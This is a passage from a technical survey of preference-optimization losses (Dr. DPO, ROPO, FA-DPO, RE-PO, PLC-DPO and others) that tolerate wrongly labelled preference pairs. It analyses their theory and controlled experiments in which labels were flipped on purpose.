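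DPO maximizes the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the recorded labels, while Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 maximizes their arithmetic mean. One label with a probability near zero can bring the geometric mean arbitrarily close to zero, but it lowers the arithmetic mean of n labels by at most 1/n.

This tolerance distorts the strength of preferences, in the opposite direction from cDPO. In the earlier comparison, people truly prefer one response with probability 0.80, and flips reduce the recorded share to 0.68. With unlimited data, Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 or below pushes the fitted probability to 1, because an arithmetic mean is highest when the model always predicts the majority choice. For β′ above 1, the fitted odds are the recorded odds raised to the power β′/(β′ − 1). At β′ = 2 this gives a probability of 0.82, which is close to the true value only by luck, since the same setting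 gives 0.94 on clean labels.

Wu and colleagues also claim that, with enough data, the Dr. DPO loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the loss under a reweighted dataset within a set distance of the original, including an "ideal" one that ranks pairs correctly. With the sign as it stands, this cannot hold for every such reweighting. Equal weights are always allowed, and for the two pairs in the toy example they give an average DPO loss of 0.55, while the Dr. DPO loss at β′ = 1 is 0.45. The bound holds for the weights that Dr. DPO selects, but those are ideal only if the pairs that the model fits best are the correctly labelled ones.

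### From small weights to dropped pairs

Dr. DPO's weights solve a small optimization problem. Among all weights that average 1, they minimize

mean[w·ℓ(m)] + β′ · mean[w log w].

The first term favours pairs with low losses, and the second penalizes uneven weights.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, keep the first term but replace the penalty with two constraints. Each weight must lie between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to the number of pairs the developer wants to keep. The total loss is then lowest when the pairs with the lowest losses have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, since moving any weight from a kept pair to a dropped one would raise the total. Reweighting under these constraints is therefore the same as filtering out the pairs with the highest losses.

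Reweighting and filtering therefore differ only in degree. The table below compares the weights each rule gives five pairs with margins from 3 to −3, scaled so that each row totals 4.

| Rule | m = 3 | m = 2 | m = 1 | m = 0 | m = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
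| Dr. DPO, β′ = 0.1 | 2.62 | 1.19 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Drop one pair in five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A very small β′ does not reproduce the filter, because Dr. DPO does not limit how much weight it gives to the few pairs that the model fits best.

ROPO alternates between training the model and dropping the highest-loss pairs, 20% of them in the recommended setting. Neither step can raise the total loss, so the loss settles, though not necessarily at a good solution. The training step uses a loss of its own, which mixes the DPO loss with a second term:

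ℓ(m) + α·σ(−m), times a constant.

The second term, σ(−m), is one minus the probability of the recorded label, so minimizing it alone has the same goal as Dr. DPO at β′ = 1. This is robust to uniform label flips even when their rate, ε, is unknown, because averaging over the flips turns σ(−m) into ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(−m), which has the same minimizer as the clean loss whenever ε is below one half.

Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss because the second term alone turns every majority preference into a certainty, which might override minority views. With α = 14, their main setting, the gradient weight peaks at 1 near m = 0 and falls to 0.27 at m = −5, never going below about 0.25. ROPO's loss therefore restrains a confidently contradicted label much less than Dr. DPO's default does, and ROPO relies on its filter for the rest. For the 80% preference, the loss fits 0.98 on clean labels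 and 0.94 at a flip rate of 0.2. Both values are too high, although flips change the fit only slightly.

Dropping a pair also loses its prompt, which might be one of the few on a sensitive topic such as occupational discrimination. ROPO tries to recover the prompt by having the model write new responses to it. It pairs each new response with each of the two originals, always labels the original as better, and adds the candidate pair with the lowest loss. This works only while the original responses are better than the model's new ones.

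### Estimating the reliability of each label

A strongly negative margin is more suspicious on a pair that annotators find difficult. Xu and colleagues use this in FA-DPO, which takes the noisy-likelihood loss and gives each pair its own flip probability,

ε = σ(ω·h + ω₀),

where h is a list of features and training fits ω and ω₀. There are six features, in three groups: the responses' lengths, how probable the model finds their text, and their implicit rewards. For each group, h contains the average over the two responses and the absolute difference between them. Long answers tire annotators, and text that a model finds improbable tends to be harder to read.

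The features change how much the model learns from a label that conflicts with its own ranking. At m = −5, the label has a gradient weight of 0.39 if its estimated flip probability is 0.01, but only 0.009 if the estimate is 0.3. When the estimate is 0.5, the weight is zero at every margin. Above 0.5 the weight is negative, so the model trains toward the opposite label.

FA-DPO starts with a warm-up that fits the flip model using what the language model has learned early in training. It then alternates between training the two models, for example with 20 batches for the flip model and 50 for the language model. The features come from probabilities that training computes anyway, so they add little computation.

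The design limits the flip model in two ways. First, the features stay the same if the responses trade places, so the flip model can learn that annotators make more mistakes when lengths differ, but not that they favour the longer response. In the length example, it would have to assign the same flip probability to two pairs with the same features, even if the better response is the longer one in the first pair and the shorter one in the second. Second, if people split evenly over two responses, the recorded labels also split evenly at any flip rate, so these pairs provide no information about the flip rate. The flip model has to learn from clearer pairs and extrapolate to near-equal ones, though flips on evenly split pairs also do the least damage.

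*RE-PO* (2025) assigns the unreliability to people instead of texts. Annotator k has a flip rate ε_k, and training alternates between two steps, a procedure statisticians call expectation-maximization. The first step computes c, the probability that each label is correct, with the same formula as for the noisy-likelihood loss but with ε_k in place of ε. The second step holds c fixed and trains on

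c·ℓ(m) + (1 − c)·ℓ(−m),

which is cDPO with a different amount of smoothing for every pair. It also updates each annotator's reliability, and the value that maximizes the likelihood is the average of c over that annotator's labels. At m = −5, a label from someone with a flip rate of 0.1 has a 6% chance of being correct, while one from someone with a flip rate of 0.01 has a 40% chance.

Just after c is computed, the gradient weight is c − σ(m), the same as in the noisy-likelihood loss. RE-PO's main addition is therefore the estimate of each annotator's reliability. If a dataset does not record who labelled what, or if one judge model labelled everything, RE-PO can estimate only a single rate and again cannot account for noise that varies from pair to pair. The method can also be used with losses other than DPO's, including IPO's.

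Neither approach has a category for pairs with no right answer. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, add one. They treat each pair as a mixture of three cases: clean, flipped and tied. PLC-DPO first standardizes the margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation, which gives z. It then computes three scores,

clean: log π_c + z/τ; flipped: log π_f − z/τ; tied: log π_t − |z|/τ_t,

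and converts them into weights that sum to 1. The π terms are starting weights and the τ terms control how sharply the weights respond to z. Clean pairs get the loss ℓ(m), flipped pairs ℓ(−m), and tied pairs log(1 + e^|m|), which pulls the margin towards zero from either side. Cho and colleagues call the weights "posterior-like", because they do not come from a full probability model and are not calibrated probabilities.

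Because PLC-DPO standardizes margins, it can count a pair as evidence of a flip even when the model agrees with the label. Late in training, for example, the average margin might be 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, so a pair at m = 0.5 would have z = −1. With equal starting weights and τ = 1, the reversed loss would then get about seven times the weight of the ordinary one. PLC-DPO reduces this risk by starting with plain DPO, strengthening the correction on a schedule, and staying close to the DPO loss for pairs without a clearly dominant case.

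### Soft labels from a judge and labels that move

A developer can also take the uncertainty from outside the model. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, start from a quality score for each response and set the target probability to

σ(k × score gap),

where k is a scaling constant that they tune on validation data. The scores came from GPT-4 ratings on a scale of 1 to 10 in one dataset, and from the net votes of Reddit users in another. If k is 0.33, a gap of 9 gives a target of 0.95 and a gap of 3 gives 0.73, so near-equal pairs exert little pull. The loss is again cDPO with a smoothing value for each pair, and every margin has a finite stopping point of k times the gap.

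The model in training does not affect these targets, but they contain the judge's errors. For example, a judge that overrates long answers gives them large score gaps and therefore confident targets. If the same scores also determined which response is labelled chosen, the target never falls below 0.5, so it can soften a wrong label but not reverse it. Kim and colleagues do not model flips, so their method has no guarantee against them.

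*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) addresses labels that mislead by chance, because the worse response sometimes wins a comparison even when no label is flipped. If the dataset compares a good response only once, one unlucky label can teach the model to avoid it. The paper constructs a problem with three responses in which the starting model is already the best available. DPO and several other methods still have at least about a 10% chance of reducing its expected reward by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

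Their algorithm, POWER-DL, combines a separate objective against overrated responses with labels that change during training. A label l starts at 1 and drifts at rate λ towards the value that would make its gradient zero. For a pair with one recorded label, that value is the model's current probability for the recorded preference. Let d be the difference between the model's log probabilities for the two responses, and let a be the learning rate times the frequency with which the dataset compares them. Then

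d changes at the rate a·(l − σ(d)), and l changes at the rate −λ·(l − σ(d)).

d and l always change in the fixed ratio a to λ, and l can fall by at most 1, so d can rise by at most a/λ. A rarely compared pair has a small a, so its label falls before the model has moved far. When a pair is compared often, the model learns faster than the label falls, and Rashidinejad and Tian prove that the model converges to the recorded preferences.

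POWER-DL therefore protects against sparse data, but the model can still learn a mistake that annotators repeat often enough. Where the data are sparse, the model keeps its original preferences, good or bad. The proof also assumes a fixed set of possible responses and treats each pair in isolation. In a language dataset, most pairs occur once and training on one affects others, so it is unclear how to count coverage.

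### Self-confirmation

In Dr. DPO, ROPO, FA-DPO, RE-PO and PLC-DPO, a label's weight depends on the model being trained, so a correct label on a hard pair looks like a mistake. Suppose a careful annotator rejects a fluent answer because it contains a factual error, but the model strongly favours it, with a margin of m = −5. If only this pair's gradient moves the margin, Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 needs about 26 times as many small steps as DPO to bring the margin to zero, before normalization. In practice, the label may never have an effect.

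The opposite failure occurs when the model learns a systematic error and its margins then match that error. In the length example, most labels favour the longer response, so the model may first learn that longer is always better. Suppose that it favours the longer response by a margin of 2 on every pair where the shorter one is better, although 60% of the labels on these pairs are correct. The table gives the net push from these pairs if they all affect the same parameters. A negative value moves the model towards the better response.

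| Loss | Net push towards the longer, worse response |
|---|---|
| DPO | −0.48 |
| Noisy likelihood, ε = 0.1 | −0.22 |
| ROPO's loss, α = 14, no filtering | −0.19 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | −0.14 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | −0.02 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 0.5 | +0.03 |
| ROPO after dropping the contradicted pairs | +0.16 |

Plain DPO corrects the mistake fastest. Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 still moves the model toward the majority label, but only barely. Below 1, the model's existing preference can override the majority, and at β′ = 0.5 a margin of about 0.4 in the wrong direction is enough to do so. This matters because Wu and colleagues found that the best β′ fell as they added noise, although they propose 1 as a default.

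The filter does worst here. Of all labels, 20% contradict the rule that longer is better: 8% are wrong labels on pairs whose better response is longer, and 12% are correct labels on pairs whose better response is shorter. If the model has learned the rule thoroughly, these pairs have the highest losses, so dropping 20% of pairs removes exactly these. The share of wrong labels falls from 16% to 10%, so the data look cleaner by the usual measure. But the longer response is now labeled as better in every remaining pair, so the data can't correct the rule.

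Methods that estimate reliability can fail in the same way. Suppose most pairs whose better response is shorter come from prompts that call for brevity, so FA-DPO's length features identify these pairs. With the margins at 2, the flip model can fit their labels perfectly by setting their flip probability to 0.63. The push towards the better response then drops to zero. RE-PO can misjudge annotators. An annotator who always picks the better response agrees with the length rule on 80% of pairs, while one who always picks the longer response agrees on all of them. A model that has fully learned the rule would rate the first annotator's reliability at 0.8 and the second's at 1.0, when the true values are the reverse.

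The usual defence is to begin with ordinary training, because networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they memorize exceptions. Randomly flipped labels share no pattern, so a model can often identify them early in training. Im and Li's theorem on early training supports this for a simple setting. However, if many annotators share a bias, the model can learn that bias during the same early training.

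The formal guarantees assume that self-confirmation doesn't occur. Liang and colleagues prove that a wrong label has a higher loss than a correct one under ROPO's second term as long as the model's probabilities are within 0.5 of their ideal values. For DPO, the probabilities must be within 0.04 in an example with true preferences of 60% and a flip rate of 0.3. But the ideal values for ROPO's term are 0 and 1, so a model within 0.5 of them already ranks both pairs correctly. Both losses also fall steadily as m rises, so for any given model they order the pairs the same way and would filter out the same ones. Any advantage of ROPO's term must come from how it changes the model during training.

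Xu and colleagues give two theorems for FA-DPO, each of which assumes what the other is meant to establish. If the flip probabilities are correct, the loss has the same minimizer as ordinary training on clean labels. If the language model's preferences are correct, and the features are bounded and varied enough, the flip model converges quickly to the right parameters. Neither theorem covers training that starts with both wrong. The likelihood alone cannot identify the correct solution, because replacing every preference p with 1 − p and every flip probability ε with 1 − ε leaves the predictions for the recorded labels unchanged. Only the starting point and the warm-up favour the solution in which most labels are right.

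*RE-PO* is guaranteed to recover the true reliability of annotators if it has the whole population of data and the model is "perfectly calibrated", meaning that its probabilities already match people's true preferences. Even modest miscalibration can distort the estimate substantially. Suppose that annotators never err and that people split 80 to 20 over a set of comparisons, but the model assigns 95% to the majority response. RE-PO then estimates a reliability of 0.83 instead of 1, because it treats ordinary differences of opinion as mistakes.

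Cho and colleagues offer no theorem for PLC-DPO, but they tested directly for self-confirmation. After they flipped 20% of labels, a randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unmodified pair about 73% of the time. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training barely changed this figure, so early mistakes do not seem to drive the weights. The average flip weight was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on unmodified pairs. Since unmodified pairs were four times as common, they received about 62% of the total flip weight. Some of that weight was appropriate, because the original data also contain errors.

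On unaltered data, the flip weight also predicted where an independent reward model would disagree with the label, and the corresponding figure was 78%. This is evidence that PLC-DPO does more than reproduce quirks the model acquired in training, but it doesn't rule out a bias that the reward model shares, such as a bias toward long answers. Cho and colleagues warn that the margin may be misleading when the model being trained and its frozen reference make the same systematic errors.

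## Controlled experiments with deliberately flipped labels

Nobody knows exactly which labels in a real preference dataset are wrong, so a developer who trains with a robust loss can't tell whether it reduced the influence of the errors or of some correct labels. Experimenters avoid this problem by flipping a known share of the labels themselves. They then train a model on the result and have a gold reward model or a strong language model score its outputs.

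In some of these experiments, the gold model also supplies the original labels, so the planted errors are the only ones by its standard. Other experiments flip labels in an existing dataset that already contains errors. In Anthropic's dialogue data, by the earlier estimate, 25–37% of the labels are wrong even in the condition with no planted flips, and flipping 40% of the labels would bring the total to 45–47%.

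### Noise rate and win rate

Gao and colleagues used gold-model labels to measure how performance falls as noise rises. They tested summarizing Reddit posts and answering users in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data. For each prompt, a 770-million-parameter version of Google's T5 model wrote eight responses, which the team randomly grouped into four pairs. The 11-billion-parameter gold model ranked each pair, and a simulated annotator then introduced errors at a total rate between 5% and 50%. The team trained the T5 model on these labels with plain DPO, repeating each experiment with 5 to 10 random seeds.

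The experiments used three kinds of simulated annotator. The random annotator flips every label with the same probability. The stochastic annotator picks the response with the higher gold score with probability σ(gap/γ), where gap is the difference between the two gold scores, so a larger γ means more errors. The Gaussian annotator adds an independent random error to each gold score before comparing them, which imitates an imperfect reward model.

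The stochastic and Gaussian annotators make most of their mistakes on pairs with nearly equal scores. On the summaries, for example, the stochastic annotator reaches 20% noise at γ = 0.9. At that setting, it mislabels 47% of pairs with a score gap of 0.1 but only 3% of pairs with a gap of 3.

At γ = 1, the stochastic annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model without any flips. The settings Gao and colleagues list imply that it would still contradict the gold ordering on about 21% of summary pairs and 29% of dialogue pairs.

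Each additional ten points of label noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still improved the model at 45% noise, with a win rate above 50% on both tasks. At 50% noise, the labels carry no information, and training made the model slightly worse.

The theory predicts roughly this shape. Under the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)², a noisy pair is worth 64% of a clean one at 10% noise, 16% at 30%, 4% at 40% and 1% at 45%. Gao and colleagues also had plenty of pairs. At four per training prompt, they would have had about 370,000 for the summaries and 640,000 for the dialogues. At 45% noise, these would be worth about 3,700 and 6,400 clean pairs, plausibly enough to improve a small model. With less data, the steep part of the curve would probably begin at a lower noise rate.

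Later papers often quote the steepest part of the curve as if it applied at every noise level. Gao and colleagues write in their abstract that 10 more percentage points of noise can lower win rate by 30 points, but they don't mention there that this drop occurs between 40% and 50% noise. Liang and colleagues repeat the figure, also without the range. Most of the flip rates implied by agreement between annotators are between 11% and 37%, where the curve is much flatter.

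At equal noise rates, the three annotators did about equal harm. This is surprising, because flipping the label on two nearly equal responses should do little harm. One possible explanation is that the early updates, which weight all pairs equally, depend only on how many more labels are right than wrong. Random flips are therefore a reasonable stand-in for mistakes on close calls. The result doesn't extend to annotators who favour a feature such as length, since none of the three has such a bias.

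Gao and colleagues also tried two standard remedies for overfitting. Raising β, which keeps the model closer to its reference, did not reduce the damage and sometimes made the results worse. Raising the dropout rate, the share of the network switched off at random during training, clearly hurt the results. The β result fits the theory, which suggests lowering β to compensate for uniform flips.

### Filtering by the gold model's confidence

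Filtering worked better, though only for some kinds of noise. Gao and colleagues defined the confidence of a pair as σ(gap), using the gold model's scores, and kept only pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 removes nothing, and each increase of 0.1 removes almost 20% of the data. A threshold of 0.8 (a gap of about 1.4) removed more than half of the pairs, but the win rate still improved under stochastic and Gaussian noise at every noise rate. The filter did not help under random noise, and a threshold of 0.99 made results worse in every condition because so few pairs remained.

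The filter that Gao and colleagues tested fails on random noise because it removes near-equal pairs, which are no more likely than other pairs to be mislabeled at random. It must use the size of the gap and ignore the recorded label, since otherwise a threshold of 0.5 would already remove every flip. A filter that checked each label against the gold ordering would catch every planted error, whatever its type, because the gold model defines what an error is. Removing near-equal pairs works when errors concentrate among them. On the summaries with 20% stochastic noise, a pair that survives a threshold of 0.8 has at most an 18% chance of a wrong label, and a pair with a large gap has almost none. With random noise, 20% of the surviving labels are wrong at any threshold.

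Liang and colleagues cite this result as a weakness of filtering with an external model, but it is better evidence against filtering by gap size alone. However, the improvement under stochastic and Gaussian noise is probably larger than a developer could expect from the same filter, because developers have no gold model and a real scoring model would misjudge some gaps.

Removing errors can't fully explain that improvement either. By the theoretical factor, 1,000 pairs at 10% noise are equivalent to 640 clean ones, but a threshold of 0.8 leaves fewer than 500. Even if every remaining label were right, the formula predicts that filtering will hurt performance whenever the original noise rate is below about 15%. The model may learn more from pairs with large gaps than from near-equal pairs, or the datasets may have been so large that halving them did little harm. Either explanation would also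 favour filtering a dataset with no wrong labels.

### Film reviews with a known flip rate

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on the much simpler task of continuing a film review so that it expresses a positive opinion. A GPT-2 model tuned on IMDb reviews received the first 20 tokens of a review and wrote four continuations, which gave six pairs. A sentiment classifier served as the gold reward model. The team took 10,000 of the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, flipped each label with probability 0.4, and trained on the result. The table gives the mean reward after different numbers of training steps.

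| Method | 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| SLiC | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

DPO's final rewards had a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.32, which is almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that mean. Nearly every review must therefore have scored close to 0 or close to 1, so about one in eight came out negative, compared with almost none for rDPO.

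Several features of the test favoured rDPO. The experimenters knew the flip rate, and they had removed near-equal pairs before flipping labels. The task also depends on a single, easily learned feature. In theory, 10,000 pairs with a flip rate of 0.4 carry only as much information as 400 clean pairs, so rDPO's perfect result suggests that a few hundred clean comparisons are enough to teach GPT-2 to write favourable reviews. On a harder task, the same loss of information might have lowered the scores.

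Mean reward also does not measure how far a model has moved from its reference, and rDPO pushes the model away hardest. On a comparison where all judges would agree, with unlimited data and ε = 0.4, DPO's margin settles at 0.41 and cDPO's at 0.08, while rDPO's keeps growing. DPO might therefore close some of the gap with a smaller β. Wu and colleagues tested this on film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, comparing reward against distance from the reference. A smaller β still did not bring DPO up to the level of training on clean labels, so weak preferences are only part of DPO's problem here.

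DPO did relatively well after 200 steps, when it had processed 3,200 pairs, less than a third of the training set. Its reward then fell to 0.72 before partly recovering. The early result fits Im and Li's theorem, in which wrong labels do little harm early in training. But the later swing is large, and differences of a few hundredths between methods may be chance.

The correction also helped in the older procedure, which trains a separate reward model. After reinforcement learning, the mean reward was 0.78 with an ordinary reward model trained on the noisy pairs, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the corrected loss, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. Smoothing therefore did better than the uncorrected loss in this procedure, although cDPO did worse than DPO. A likely reason is that a smoothed reward model still ranks responses correctly, so reinforcement learning can keep increasing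 the reward even if the differences between scores are small. In cDPO, smoothing directly limits how far the language model can move.

### Chat models with random flips

Liang and colleagues tested larger models on less tidy tasks. They flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the existing labels in two dialogue datasets, UltraFeedback and Alpaca Comparison, and in the Reddit summaries, then trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on each dataset. GPT-4 judged the dialogue models' answers against those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and the generated summaries against the dataset's chosen ones. The table averages the win rates over the six combinations of model and dataset.

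| Method | No planted flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | Loss from 0% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.3 | 59.3 | 55.3 | 10.0 |
| IPO | 64.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 7.3 |
| cDPO | 59.9 | 55.9 | 52.6 | 7.2 |
| rDPO | 63.4 | 60.5 | 59.0 | 4.4 |
| ROPO | 74.9 | 74.1 | 73.0 | 1.9 |

Plain DPO lost only four points on average when the share of deliberately flipped labels rose from 20% to 40%, far less than the 30-point drop that Liang and colleagues quote in their introduction. However, the drop varied widely between tasks. With Llama-2-7B, DPO's win rate on the summaries fell from 56.8% to 35.2%. With Mistral-7B on Alpaca Comparison, it fell only from 69.8% to 65.8%.

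The results for rDPO are better than Liang and colleagues' description suggests. They conclude that rDPO and cDPO can't reliably reduce the effect of noise, and blame the difficulty of matching ε to the true rate. On average, though, rDPO's score fell less than half as much as DPO's and was almost four points higher at 40% flips. Without planted flips, it was about two points lower, as one might expect from a correction that adds variance. cDPO scored below DPO at every noise level, as well as in the film review experiment. Both experiments therefore support the theoretical objection that smoothing further weakens preferences that flips have already weakened.

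ROPO's performance fell the least, but the method combines its own loss function, a filter, and new responses for the prompts that the filter removes. Liang and colleagues tested these components separately for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback.

| Version | No planted flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| Loss and filter | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
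| Loss, filter and new responses | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

At 40% flips, ROPO's loss alone adds 3.7 points to DPO's score and the filter adds another 1.7. The loss also contributes more at 20% flips, so these results don't support the ROPO paper's claim that the filter is the most effective part. The new responses help most when there are no planted flips. Without the new responses, ROPO scores slightly below DPO in that condition, so its advantage there comes from extra training pairs rather than better handling of noise. DPO's score of 90.6 is a published result for an existing model, Zephyr-7B-β, rather than a run from the paper's own experiments, which makes DPO's apparent drop under noise less certain.

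The filter found many of the deliberately flipped labels. After training Llama-2-7B on the summaries, Liang and colleagues examined the 20% of pairs with the highest losses. Flipped labels made up about 60% of this group under ROPO's loss and 34% under DPO's. The two losses order pairs identically, so the difference must come from what each model had learned. Even with ROPO, about 40% of the pairs in the group had labels that had not been flipped.

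Longer training widened the gap between the methods. With 20% of the summary labels flipped, the win rate of Mistral-7B trained with DPO fell from 56.8% after one epoch (a full pass through the data) to 48.6% after three, while ROPO's rose from 68.8% to 77.8%. This pattern, like DPO's early result on film reviews, suggests that developers who suspect that many labels are wrong should stop DPO early.

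Wu and colleagues tested Dr. DPO by using it to train Pythia-2.8B, an open model from EleutherAI, on Anthropic's dialogues. They measured preference accuracy, which is the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the label. They also measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the dataset's chosen one. All figures are percentages.

| Loss | Accuracy, 0% flipped | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, 0% flipped | Win rate, 40% flipped |
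|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 61.3 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| cDPO | 63.5 | 61.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.5 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Accuracy fell slowly as the flip rate rose to 20% and faster beyond that, much as in Gao and colleagues' curves. Dr. DPO had the highest accuracy at every flip rate. Its true advantage may be larger than the measured one, because errors in the test labels shrink the differences between methods. If a quarter of those labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes, a model that ranks a fraction p of pairs correctly has a measured accuracy of 0.25 + 0.5p. Dr. DPO's lead of 3.6 points over DPO at 40% flips would then correspond to 7.2 points of true accuracy.

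The win rates are harder to interpret. Dr. DPO's win rate rose by five points when Wu and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, although its accuracy fell by more than seven. Wrong labels should not improve a model's writing, so the judge's verdicts may vary by several points between runs, or the flips may have kept the model from overtraining. At 40% flips, Dr. DPO had a KL divergence, the standard measure of distance from the reference model, of 7.96, compared with 8.32 for DPO, so greater distance does not explain its lead over DPO. Dr. DPO also beat DPO on MT-Bench, another benchmark, both with and without planted flips, which makes its advantage over DPO more credible than the apparent benefit of noise.

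### Flips that depend on length

Random flips suit a loss such as Dr. DPO because the wrong labels share no pattern that the model could learn. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested wrong labels that do share a pattern. They again trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues, but chose which labels to flip by response length, so that the data favoured shorter responses. At flip rates of 20% and above, Dr. DPO's accuracy fell below that of plain DPO.

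Suppose, for example, that the longer response is better in half of all pairs, and that every flip falls on one of these pairs. With 20% of all labels flipped, the labels favour the shorter response in 70% of pairs. Once the model has learned this preference, Dr. DPO gives little weight to the remaining correct labels for long responses. Those labels still make up 60% of the labels on pairs where the longer response is better, so a loss that did not down-weight them could correct the mistake. With 30% of all labels flipped, 60% of the labels on these pairs are wrong, and no loss can recover the true preference from these labels alone, even though the overall flip rate is well below half.

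Cho, Kim and Kim propose a different loss, GAPO, which was the most accurate method in their test under both random and length-dependent flips. GAPO scores responses by their average log probability per token and uses no reference model. For each batch, it moves the model's parameters a short distance in the direction that lowers the average margin fastest, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins fall most. A pair's weight therefore does not depend directly on whether the model agrees with its label, which may be why GAPO's accuracy declined smoothly while Dr. DPO's collapsed.

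GAPO only weakly separates wrong labels from right ones. When 20% of labels were randomly flipped, the flipped pairs had an average weight 16.9% lower than the other pairs at the end of the first epoch. By the end of training, 30.1% of the labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs were flipped, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth. PLC-DPO's weights for flipped and unmodified pairs overlapped similarly. Mild reweighting limits both the benefit when the model classifies a label correctly and the damage when it misclassifies one.

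A second experiment gives weaker evidence of GAPO's robustness. Cho, Kim and Kim trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with 20% of the labels flipped at random and measured the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2. GAPO scored 27.8%, Dr. DPO 27.4%, and SimPO, an earlier loss that uses the same per-token scores, 25.1%. Without flips, GAPO had scored 35.7% and SimPO 32.1%. Both kept 78% of their original score, so GAPO's lead over SimPO under noise reflects its higher original score rather than greater tolerance of noise. Its 0.4-point lead over Dr. DPO is also smaller than the standard deviation between GAPO training runs, which was 0.7 points without flips.

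Gao and colleagues also tested non-random noise, using stochastic and Gaussian annotators that made errors mostly on near-equal pairs. Plain DPO's performance fell about as much as it did with random flips. Together with the length test, this suggests that uneven noise is especially harmful only when the errors follow a feature the model can learn. The evidence is still thin, since the length test measured only how the models ranked existing responses, and it came from a team comparing its own method with competitors.

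### Planted flips and real annotators

Most of these experiments date from 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced, such as T5, GPT-2 and Llama 2. The length test is from 2026 but used Pythia-2.8B, a model from 2023. Cho and colleagues evaluated PLC-DPO on somewhat newer models, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, with at most 8 billion parameters. All of these models are small compared with the leading models of 2026, and the results may not carry over to those, because the starting model matters even among models of the same size. When Liang and colleagues flipped 40% of the summary labels, DPO lost 13.4 points with Mistral-7B and 21.6 with Llama-2-7B.

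Real annotators share mistakes, such as preferring responses with broken links, and larger models would not solve this problem. A model can learn these mistakes from thousands of pairs, just as Pythia could learn to prefer short responses. An experimenter who plants a length bias knows to test for it, but nobody has a list of real annotators' biases, and a judge model that shares them would reward the model for learning them.

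Known flip rates also give rDPO an advantage it would not have in practice, where the developer must guess the flip rate ε. An experiment that sets ε to the planted rate tests rDPO's correction only in the case where that guess is exactly right.

Finally, every planted flip has a correct label that a method could in principle restore, but a pair with natural noise may not have one. The higher estimate for OpenAI's training labelers, 0.27, assumes that they guess at random on some pairs. If people are evenly split on those pairs, there is no correct label for relabelling to restore. Removing the pairs would save computation and might make training more stable, but it would not give the developer the improvement that Gao and colleagues' curves show between 27% noise and none.

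## Studies that score or relabel existing pairs to find the bad ones

Outside an experiment, a developer who wants to drop or relabel bad pairs needs a measurable sign that a label is unreliable. People who judge the same pair may disagree, or an annotator may report only a weak preference, such as "slightly better" rather than "much better". A developer can also train reward models and look at the gap between the two responses' rewards, or use the language model's own implicit margin.

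| Signal | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among annotators | Several times as many labels | Mistakes that annotators share; differences of taste look like errors |
| Strength stated by the annotator | One more question per label | Confident mistakes |
| Reward gap, or a vote of reward models | Training the scoring models and running them on every pair | Biases in the labels that the scoring models learned from |
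| Implicit margin | Almost nothing during training, several extra runs for a held-out version | The same biases; hard pairs look like wrong labels |

These signals do not select the same pairs. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted pairs into easy, medium and difficult by a held-out version of the implicit margin. The three groups overlapped heavily on two other measures, the reward gap from a separate reward model called ArmoRM and the difference between GPT-4's ratings.

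### Ten reward models on Anthropic's dialogues

Wang and colleagues trained their ten reward models, each based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, on Anthropic's dialogue data, which has about 170,000 pairs. All ten used the same training pairs in different random orders, with a tenth of the data held out for validation. For each pair, the researchers averaged the ten models' gaps between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that the models favoured the response labelled as rejected. That share includes the models' own mistakes, so it is not an estimate of the flip rate, although it equals the lower of the two rates implied by the 63% agreement figure.

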